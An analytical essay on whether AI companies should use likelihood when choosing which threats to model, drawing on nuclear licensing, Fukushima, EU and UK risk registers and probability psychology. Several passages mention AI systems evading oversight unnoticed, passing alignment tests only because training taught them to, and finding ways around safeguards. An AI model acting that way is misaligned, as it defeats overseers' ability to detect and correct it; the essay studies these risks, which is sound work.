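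The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board didn't believe the 95% figure. The company had at first offered only 15 of 121 accident reports to support it. The air force had written those reports to find out why aircraft crashed, not whether pilots had avoided things on the ground, and they contained many examples of pilots making mistakes under stress.

The board also found an error by the NRC's own staff. They had counted only half of the flights, because the aircraft on the far side of each formation would probably miss the site, but they still divided by the full ten miles. Half of the path is also out of range, and excluding it along with those aircraft leaves the result unchanged.

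This is a good argument for a stated cut-off. Utah could challenge each number, the judges could explain which ones they accepted, and anyone can redo the sum. When a company says only that a threat isn't "a real risk", nobody outside can find a mistake of this kind.

The cut-off depended on severity. For a reactor it would have been one in ten million, and the company would apparently have had to concede. The NRC chose one in a million for the store because an accident there would do less harm. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had proposed a more general version in 1967. He drew a curve on which larger releases of radiation had to be less probable, with especially strict limits on the largest. A cut-off that falls as severity rises is closer to a limit on expected harm than a fixed one is.

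The board eventually ruled 2–1 for the company after a second trial on how likely a crash was to break open one of the inner canisters holding the fuel (NRC, 2005). The majority put the probability of such a crash at less than one in a million per year. If the earlier estimate of 4.29 hits in a million still held, fewer than about one in four hits could have broken open a canister. Outsiders can't check the majority's estimate because the full reasoning contains protected security information. That September, the NRC rejected Utah's final appeals and authorised its staff to issue the licence.

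Whether the board was too strict in 2003 depends on which event is considered. The board asked about the probability of a hit, while the later trial concerned the probability of a dangerous hit. A team that uses a cut-off has to specify which event it applies to. In the grid example, the cut-off could apply to the intrusion, the blackout or the deaths, each less probable than the one before.

The method of calculation can matter as much as the definition. According to the NRC, analysts estimated 2.7 aircraft impacts per million years at the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut using the plant's published size, and 23 using an effective size calculated with a different model. The NRC also advises caution about calculated core damage rates below one in 100,000 per year, which is a hundred times the usual cut-off for outside hazards to reactors.

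### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast and cut off almost all its power. Three reactors melted down. The wave reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level, and the main buildings of the damaged reactors stood at 10 metres.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, had originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 the company raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from Japan's society of civil engineers, and later to 6.1 metres.

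Much higher estimates were available. Also in 2002, the government's earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. It put the chance at about 20% within 30 years for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site. Another calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres.

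TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast, partly because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima itself. They asked the society of civil engineers to study the question and didn't build new flood defences in the meantime. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-metre forecast on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

A correct estimate of the danger combined with too high a cut-off doesn't explain TEPCO's inaction, because any cut-off of the kind nuclear regulators use would have kept this tsunami on the list. A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 per year, which is 20,000 times the cut-off of one in ten million that some countries use for human-caused accidents near reactors.

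The original estimate of 3.1 metres was wrong because the designers used the highest wave in a short record to estimate the highest wave that could come. No choice of cut-off can correct that error. By 2008 the company had a much better estimate but failed to act on it.

Judges have disagreed about how much difference action would have made. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state wasn't liable, because a sea wall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake. A dissenting judge argued that the company could also have waterproofed the buildings.

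The managers' request for more research looked reasonable, and an AI company could easily make a similar one. If a team first estimates that a threat is serious, it can always ask for a better estimate. Unless the team has decided in advance what to do while it waits, it will treat the threat the same way as one it has dropped.

### Europe's exception for very large disasters

Governments also have to choose which disasters to plan for. Under the European Commission's *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010), EU countries drawing up lists of hazards should consider at least every significant hazard with a yearly chance of 1% or more and an impact above set thresholds. These thresholds are more than 50 people affected (killed, badly injured, seriously ill or permanently displaced), costs above €100 million, and serious political or social effects.

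A floor of 1% per year is very high compared with the nuclear cut-offs. Used alone, it would remove the Fukushima tsunami, at one in 500. But the European Commission says countries should also consider rarer hazards if their likely impact exceeds 0.6% of the country's gross national income. It gives volcanic eruptions and tsunamis as examples, and doesn't set a lower floor for these rarer hazards.

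In a country with an income of €3 trillion, the exception starts at €18 billion. This would help the two analysts who disagreed about the grid attack, because only one of their estimates is above the 1% floor. If they agree that the blackout would cost €25 billion, it goes on the list anyway. They would need to settle its probability only if they expected it to cost less than €18 billion.

The European Commission also allows for hazards whose probability nobody can assess. If the evidence is weak but the harm could be large and irreversible, a country can include the hazard and describe the risk in words, without treating the missing estimate as a low probability.

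The guidelines advise countries to look mainly one to five years ahead, since it takes about five years to plan investments against a risk. That seems sensible for floods, but it is less helpful for a hazard that is growing quickly, which may have a low probability now and a high one by the time the defences are ready. Some countries therefore also look 25 to 35 years ahead for emerging risks.

The lists are still short enough to use. The European Commission suggests 50 to 100 scenarios for a first list, and a country new to the work may analyse only the 10 to 20 most important in depth.

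### Britain's worst case and Covid-19

The UK government publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside extremely unlikely ones. The government thus uses likelihood both to choose which version of each risk to describe and to compare the risks.

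In recent editions of the British list, officials estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. Charts in the early-2010s editions started at a likelihood of one in 20,000 over five years, or about one in 100,000 per year. This was a thousand times lower than Europe's general cut-off, so the British list could include much rarer events.

The 2017 register also included pandemic influenza, with a projected toll of up to 750,000 deaths. It listed emerging infectious diseases separately, the category that best fits Covid-19, but projected that these would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

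The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too much on a single scenario, influenza, and had not thought enough about other diseases that could spread as widely. They had also concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people rather than on preventing the disease from spreading. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. The government broadly accepted this in January 2025 and pointed to changes it had already made to its methods.

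A lower probability floor wouldn't have helped, because both kinds of disease were already on the list. The planners misjudged severity. They had one very bad scenario for influenza and one mild scenario for all new diseases, with nothing in between. Choosing threats by severity first could have led to the same mistake, since a disease expected to kill 100 people would have ranked low.

The European Commission recognized part of the problem in 2010, when it called the uncertainties in using a "reasonable worst case" to select scenarios "immense". A single scenario is easy to plan around, but people may forget that it represents a whole group of scenarios. An AI company could have the same problem if its threat model for biology described only a known virus, or its threat model for loss of control described only an AI system that copies itself to another computer.

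### How far the defence of cut-offs goes

The main defence of cut-offs is that nearly all the hazards they remove never happen. Suppose a nuclear plant drops 50 hazards at exactly one in ten million per year and runs for 60 years. The chance that any of them occurs is about

50 × 0.0000001 × 60 = 0.0003

or one in 3,300. Studying all 50 in detail would take years of work, which engineers could better spend on likelier accidents.

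But a record without accidents is only weak evidence that the estimates were right. If every hazard were really a hundred times more likely, the chance of one occurring in those 60 years would be only about 3%. A regulator could be wrong by a factor of 100 and probably never find out. Being able to audit a cut-off is therefore more valuable, because people have to find mistakes by checking the calculation rather than by waiting for an accident.

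Regulators have applied probability cut-offs mostly to hazards that no one causes deliberately. The IAEA leaves sabotage out of its guidance on external hazards. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board considered only accidental crashes, while the NRC dealt with terrorism separately. The European Commission excluded terrorism and other malicious threats from its guidelines. Britain estimates the likelihood of attacks, but over a shorter period than for accidents.

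People's decisions are hard to predict, even in accidents. The judges in the Skull Valley case had decades of F-16 crash data and little trouble settling the crash rate, but they couldn't accept a precise figure for what a trained pilot would do in the last minute before ejecting. A company applying a cut-off to AI misuse would have to predict the behaviour of people it knows far less about.

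## Arguments for leaving probability out of triage

A company that ignores likelihood when it first chooses its threats doesn't have to make such predictions at the point when it knows least. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of unprecedented harms well enough at this stage to rank threats by it.
2. Missing a threat costs more than modelling one that didn't merit it.
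3. A later stage will bring likelihood back, so leaving it out at the start does little damage.
4. Likelihood isn't fixed, because attackers adapt, AI systems become more capable, and a company's safeguards depend on which threats it chose.

Early estimates are too rough to rank similar threats, though they are often good enough to separate serious threats from far-fetched ones. The weakest part of the case is the promise to deal with probability at a later stage, because companies' later estimates have also been very uncertain. The premises that threats can be missed and that likelihoods change are largely true, but they support using probability carefully more than leaving it out.

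### What 272 experts could tell a triage team

A team that wanted likelihoods this early would have to rely mostly on expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 AI experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

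The experts considered 24 kinds of threat, but each rated only those they knew about, so each threat was rated by between 34 and 163 people. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

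If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave all 24 threats a better than 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Threat | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
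| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

A triage team would find it hard to rank threats with these figures because every interval overlaps with every other. A cut-off wouldn't help either, because any cut-off below about 1% per year, which is roughly a 5% chance over five years, would leave all 24 threats on the list. However, the categories are very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone criminals, and narrower scenarios would surely differ more in likelihood.

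The intervals also understate the uncertainty. They measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for threats with no track record, such as misaligned AI. For a threat like cybercrime, past cases give experts some basis for their estimates. So the estimates are least reliable for the unprecedented threats that frontier companies most need to choose among.

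Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the figures may be too high. Their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and they may worry most about the threats they work on. The experts may also have been estimating different events, since a million deaths and $100 billion in losses both count as catastrophic.

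Forecasting studies have found wide gaps too. In a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Rosenberg and colleagues later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Even after long discussions, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 170, slightly more than the factor of 150 between the two analysts of the blackout.

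### Why very low estimates deserve suspicion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem that is worst for the smallest probabilities. When experts calculate the risk of a disaster, their answer holds only if their analysis is sound. To get the overall risk, one has to add the chance that the analysis is flawed and the disaster happens anyway:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

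Suppose a report gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000,000. The analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 10,000.

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The corrected risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would have been almost the same if the report had said one in a trillion. A regulator with a cut-off at one in ten million would have dropped this hazard based on the report's figure, although the corrected risk is just above the cut-off.

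A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all got the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Analysts can go wrong in their theory, in the model they build from it or in their arithmetic. If the chances of these mistakes are 0.1%, 1% and 0.1%, the chance of at least one is

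1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. That would raise the risk in the example to more than one in a million.

An estimate that is already close to zero can't have overstated the risk by much, although most flawed estimates could as easily be too high as too low. A second, independent analysis is a better remedy. If each analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million.

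*Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster there was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small, though the collider may well be safe.

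AI companies can make this kind of mistake too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During those eleven months, any risk estimate that assumed the filters covered all use was wrong, however careful the rest of the estimate was.

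The same correction can change a decision about the blackout. The optimistic analyst put the chance of deaths at one in 10,000 per year, which is below a cut-off of one in 1,000. Suppose the optimist accepts a 10% chance that the pessimist's figure of 1.5% is the right one:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.015 ≈ 0.0016

That is about one in 630, so the threat stays on the list. This is a good reason to keep a severe threat even when its calculated probability is tiny. But it doesn't show that a team should avoid estimating probabilities, because the correction requires two more of them. The correction also makes little difference to estimates like the Delphi panel's, since a small chance of error barely changes a risk of 10%.

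### Rough severities and rough likelihoods

Severity may be just as hard to estimate as probability, and Britain's planning before Covid-19 is an example. The Delphi panel's average severities are no easier to rank than its likelihoods, since the top five all lie between 3.44 and 3.49. These averages also understate the worst outcomes, as scores in failure mode and effects analysis do, because a catastrophe counts as only one point worse than a severe harm.

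People who favour severity can reply that a team doing triage only has to decide whether the harm could exceed its threshold, not estimate an exact death toll. The team can see that an engineered pandemic might kill millions without knowing how many groups would try to cause one, but it would need that number and much else to estimate the likelihood. This reply works for sorting threats into severe and less severe, but it doesn't help a team choose among ten threats that could all kill millions.

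Likelihood estimates can be rough and still useful. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow the method that nuclear engineers use to trace chains of failures. Because there is too little history to calculate exact probabilities, they ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, for example with each band ten times the last, and to write down their evidence and assumptions.

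Such bands become less useful as the errors in the estimates grow. Suppose any likelihood might be ten times too high or too low. Two equally severe threats whose estimates differ by less than a factor of 100 could then be ranked in the wrong order, because the higher estimate might be too high and the lower one too low. Bands can therefore separate an AI-assisted pandemic from an attack that needs a dozen unlikely coincidences, but they can't rank the Delphi panel's top five. The two analysts would also still place the blackout two bands apart.

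Some people go further and say that a team has no choice but to use rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch couldn't consult large statistical trials, and managers still had to decide. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and disputed estimates. This argument is convincing for a decision to launch a shuttle or release an AI model, but a triage team can choose threats by severity and a causal path for now, as long as somebody estimates likelihood before the release.

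### When missing a threat is worse than wasting a model

The costs of the two errors can differ enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat model costs $200,000 and that modelling a threat that merits it prevents $200 million in damage on average. The company should then model a doubtful threat if the chance that it merits a model is above

$200,000 ÷ $200,000,000 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. The difference in costs is a good reason to include many threats that will probably turn out not to matter. But the company still needs a rough idea of which threats fall below one in 1,000, so the argument lowers the bar for probability without removing it.

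The calculation also assumes that the company can pay for one more model. On a fixed budget, every wasted model means one more missed threat, so the cost of the waste is whatever damage that threat could do, rather than $200,000. Most of the difference between wasting a model and missing a threat then disappears.

A team usually finds out that it has wasted a threat model, for example when its analysts discover that a step in the attack is impossible. It may never find out that it has missed a threat, because without a threat model it has no test that could produce a surprising result. So the team tends to correct waste by the next round, while a miss can last for years. But the threat that a wasted model displaces may also stay missed for years, so if two threats are equally severe and only one place is left, the team should choose the one that is more likely to merit it.

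The average harm from missing a threat depends heavily on the rarest outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. He said we have so little experience of extreme warming that the probability of terrible outcomes may fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Under some assumptions, the expected loss then has no upper limit, and the rarest disasters dominate any cost-benefit analysis.

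Suppose a threat has four possible outcomes. In the first case below, each tenfold rise in deaths halves an outcome's yearly chance. In the second, it divides that chance by 100.

| Deaths | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected deaths | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
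| 1 million | 0.125% | 1,250 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

A team that ignores every outcome with a chance below one in 500 per year leaves out 80% of the expected deaths in the first case and 10% in the second. A cut-off therefore does little harm when a threat has a thin tail, but it badly understates the risk when the tail is fat.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's most dramatic result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and people would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. They don't behave that way towards asteroids, for instance. Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus's reply weakens the claim that rare catastrophes must outweigh everything else. Dropping them still isn't safe, because the fat-tail column in the table stops at a million deaths and depends on neither condition. No one has enough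 data to say which column most AI threats resemble.

### What happened when likelihood came back

Leaving likelihood out of triage is much easier to defend if developers reliably assess it at a later stage. The EU Code requires signatories to do this, and Anthropic does it in its Risk Reports. For example, Anthropic had already included misalignment among its required threats when it assessed how likely misalignment was to end in catastrophe.

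Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade its oversight unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February. The report therefore brings likelihood back, but mainly in words, and a reader can't tell whether "low" is closer to one in 100 or one in 100,000.

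METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, so a deeper one might have been more or less favourable.

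The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the most serious problem for the third premise. A later estimate can correct triage only if it would have been different for a more dangerous model. A result of "low" is not evidence about the model if the method would have produced it either way.

METR's reviews of a second threat, automated research, reached similarly mixed conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low. It would probably have disagreed with only Anthropic's evidence to go on, which included a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no". Other evidence that appeared after the model's release persuaded it.

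Greater access didn't settle the matter. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

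Better methods may come. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two leading proposals for putting numbers on AI risk:

- **Scenario-based estimation** divides a threat into steps and estimates each one, much as the two analysts did for the blackout.
- **Bayesian networks** link many uncertain factors so that new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The proposal uses them to set thresholds for AI systems.

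After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues still listed the structure, scope and validation of such models, and the way they combine evidence, as open questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about loss of control. She writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the systems to pass them.

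Much of the uncertainty would remain even after a perfect test of an AI system. If a test proved that the system could find the flaw in the grid's software, both analysts would be certain of the first step towards the blackout.

optimist: 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

pessimist: 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

They now differ by a factor of 30 instead of 150. Their remaining disagreement is about criminals, the grid operator's defences and the length of the blackout, and no test of the AI system can resolve it. To reduce it, the company would need evidence about the outside world, such as records of attempted attacks.

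A later stage also can't estimate the likelihood of a threat that triage dropped. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning the pathways it studied cover the danger well enough. A company can support such a claim only by trying hard to think of other pathways, and it may overlook the same ones each time. Even a good estimate at a later stage helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so in time at Fukushima.

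The third premise is therefore only partly right. Companies do consider likelihood after triage, when they know more about what their models can do. But that later estimate may still be imprecise, and a team has good reason to record its rough guesses at triage so it can compare the two.

### Likelihoods that change with the choice

If a threat is unlikely because of existing precautions, dropping it for its low probability can make it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's filters reduce the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack from 1% to 0.1%. If the team drops the threat because 0.1% is so low, nobody maintains the filters and the chance goes back to 1%. To avoid this, the team has to estimate the likelihood as if the company took no precautions, as Stelling and colleagues recommend.

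The Delphi study shows how much safeguards can change a ranking. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate every threat again, assuming companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from 17% to 7%. That put it below environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%, neither of which had been among the five most severe before. The question didn't say which precautions were taken, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

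Growing capabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a threat has a chance of one in 10,000 this year and becomes ten times as likely each year as AI systems improve. A cut-off of one in 1,000 would exclude it from modeling today. In two years its chance would be one in 100, and the company would have no threat model or safeguards for it.

In both examples, a team can still use likelihood if it makes its estimates conditional. It could estimate the probability of a deadly attack on the grid within two years, assuming that an AI system can find unknown flaws in the software and that the company adds no new safeguards. Because the estimate assumes both the system's ability and the company's response, the team can make it before either is known. But the number of estimates grows quickly. With three levels of capability, each with and without safeguards, a list of 50 threats needs 300 estimates.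 A team could reduce the work by using one set of conditions for every threat, such as the capabilities it expects in two years and no new safeguards.

Probability is harder to estimate when attackers adapt. If a company blocks one route to a weapon, criminals will look for another, so an estimate made for the old route may no longer apply. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The example shows that people can analyse deliberate attacks before they happen, but the estimated cost of a specified attack measures only its severity. An insurer that wants to know how often it will have to pay must also estimate how often terrorists will try and succeed.

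With misalignment, the AI system itself may adapt. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, a capable AI system might find a way around its safeguards that its developers never considered. A conditional estimate for such a system holds only for the version the developers tested, so they have to make a new estimate when they retrain the system or give it new tools.

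## Arguments for keeping probability in triage

Critics of severity-first triage argue that even a team that makes no estimates considers likelihood, whether or not it admits it, when deciding which disasters to write down. They also argue that people who concentrate on terrible outcomes lose track of how probable those outcomes are. Finally, they argue that if an imagined disaster can be as bad as anyone likes, the most far-fetched one will always rank first.

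These arguments are decisive against screening by severity alone but weaker against the milder rule, which first requires a causal path to the harm. A team using that rule still has to compare likelihoods if more threats pass than it can model, but it can often do so without numbers. Some of the psychological evidence also counts against likelihood estimates.

### A list with no natural end

Adding another event, such as a heatwave during a blackout, can make any disaster scenario worse. A team that considers only severity has no reason to stop adding events, a problem that helped end the US worst-case rule. In practice, the team stops when somebody calls the scenario silly, which is a judgement about likelihood.

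In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) show how such a judgement can go unnoticed. They compile a library of AI crises to help governments decide which abilities they need in an emergency. Because they distrust forecasts, they give every scenario the same weight, but they concede that the make-up of the library then becomes "the implicit weighting". Suppose a company's team writes 40 extremely severe scenarios, 30 about biology and 10 about loss of control. If it picks five at random, on average 3.75 of them will be about biology. The team has treated biology as three times as important as loss of control, perhaps only because it employs more biologists.

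Focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody knows the odds, as even Sunstein (2002), a leading critic of people who ignore probability, accepts in *Probability Neglect*. The usual rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It works when the options are fixed and their outcomes are known. In triage, the team has to imagine the outcomes and can keep adding worse ones, so the worst case keeps changing.

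People who favour severity first reply that a plausibility test is enough. It certainly gets rid of the AI system that knocks the Moon out of orbit. It has more trouble with long stories in which each step is believable. If a path has twelve steps and each has an even chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole is

0.5¹² ≈ 0.00024

or about one in 4,100. With a one-in-ten chance at each step, it is one in a trillion. An analyst who checks the steps one at a time could pass both stories.

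A team could demand evidence for each step, as US environmental agencies had to after 1986. It could also reject paths with more than, say, six steps. That would be a crude likelihood test, since long chains tend to be improbable, and analysts could avoid rejection by describing two steps as one.

The bigger difficulty is that too many threats may pass if they only need a causal path. If 200 scenarios have one, most of them could kill millions of people, and the team can model only five, severity can't settle which five to choose. The team then picks whichever threats it thought of first, knows most about, or finds most frightening.

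There is a good answer to part of this argument. A team can put every version of the grid attack under one threat model, so that nobody gains an extra place on the list by inventing variants. The team can also compare some likelihoods without estimating them. A scenario that adds an event to another can't be more likely than the original, so when both are above the severity threshold, the team can choose the one without the extra event.

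A plausibility test is enough to remove stories that nobody should take seriously, but to choose the last few threats to model, someone has to ask which of two is more likely.

### Seven dollars to avoid an electric shock

The second argument is about psychology. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In the experiment that Sunstein relies on most, people imagined that they were due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome. For some of them this was a $20 penalty, and for others a painful but harmless electric shock. Each person was told one probability and said how much they would pay to get out of the study. The median answers were:

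| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rises 99-fold from the first column to the second. Payments to avoid the penalty rise 18-fold, but payments to avoid the shock rise by less than half. If escaping an almost certain shock is worth $10, escaping a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times that.

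Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar effect with pleasant outcomes. Given a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% of people chose the money when both were certain, but 65% chose the kiss when each had only a 1% chance.

In a study closer to a real policy decision, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students read a gruesome description of the disease.

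| Description | Mean payment, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 |

The tenfold rise in risk had a smaller effect on the students who read the gruesome version, as Sunstein had predicted. But the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment adds little to the case that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability. The firmer result is that across the whole sample, ten times the risk only about doubled what people would pay. Other studies Sunstein describes found the same insensitivity without frightening details. In one, people offered roughly the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

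Later work has reproduced the basic pattern but disputed the reason for it. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in 2010 that feelings aren't necessary to produce it. People can multiply $20 by a probability, at least roughly, but it is much less obvious how to multiply an object or an experience by one. If they are right, the problem would affect almost every AI threat, frightening or not, because a pandemic or a loss of control doesn't have a price.

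None of these people chose threats professionally, and most of the payments were imaginary. Sunstein expects experts to pay more attention to probability than the public does. But in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that companies and governments can also overreact, partly because they have to respond to people who do and partly because of their own tendencies.

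A severity-first team may be especially exposed because its members spend their first meetings describing the worst outcomes they can think of and don't ask how likely those outcomes are until much later.

### When more detail makes a story seem likelier

Vivid descriptions also distort estimates of probability, so asking about the odds doesn't solve the problem. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this, including one with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations.

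The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a reason for the suspension.

Their best-known example describes a politically active woman called Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and feminist" over "bank teller". Many other researchers have since found the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, but they disagree about how much of it comes from the wording. In another of the 1983 experiments, about heart attacks, 65% of people made the mistake when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description.

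Picturing an event can have a similar effect. In 1978 John Carroll reported that, just before the 1976 presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. He found a similar effect for a college football team's coming season. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine one with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

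If that carries over to AI, a team will overrate threats with a clear plot, such as a hacker switching off a city's power, and underrate ones that are hard to picture, such as a gradual loss of control. Threat modelling could make this worse because it turns vague dangers into detailed sequences of events.

These findings support considering probability, but they also give a reason to distrust estimates from people who have just written the scenarios. A company could ask a second group to estimate the odds from one-line descriptions. It could also ask for a frequency, such as how many of 1,000 similar years would include the blackout.

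People often treat a small risk as if it were zero. In one study that Sunstein cites in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Sunstein argues that reminding people of real disasters can correct this kind of neglect. If a company has wrongly dismissed a threat, a vivid, concrete story may be the best way to get the company to consider it.

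### What the United States prepared for after 2001

In the mid-2000s, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to help federal, state and local agencies prepare for emergencies. Twelve were about terrorism, including attacks with a nuclear bomb, anthrax, nerve gas and contaminated food. The other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues say that this mix skewed the list of abilities the government wanted agencies to have, and that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

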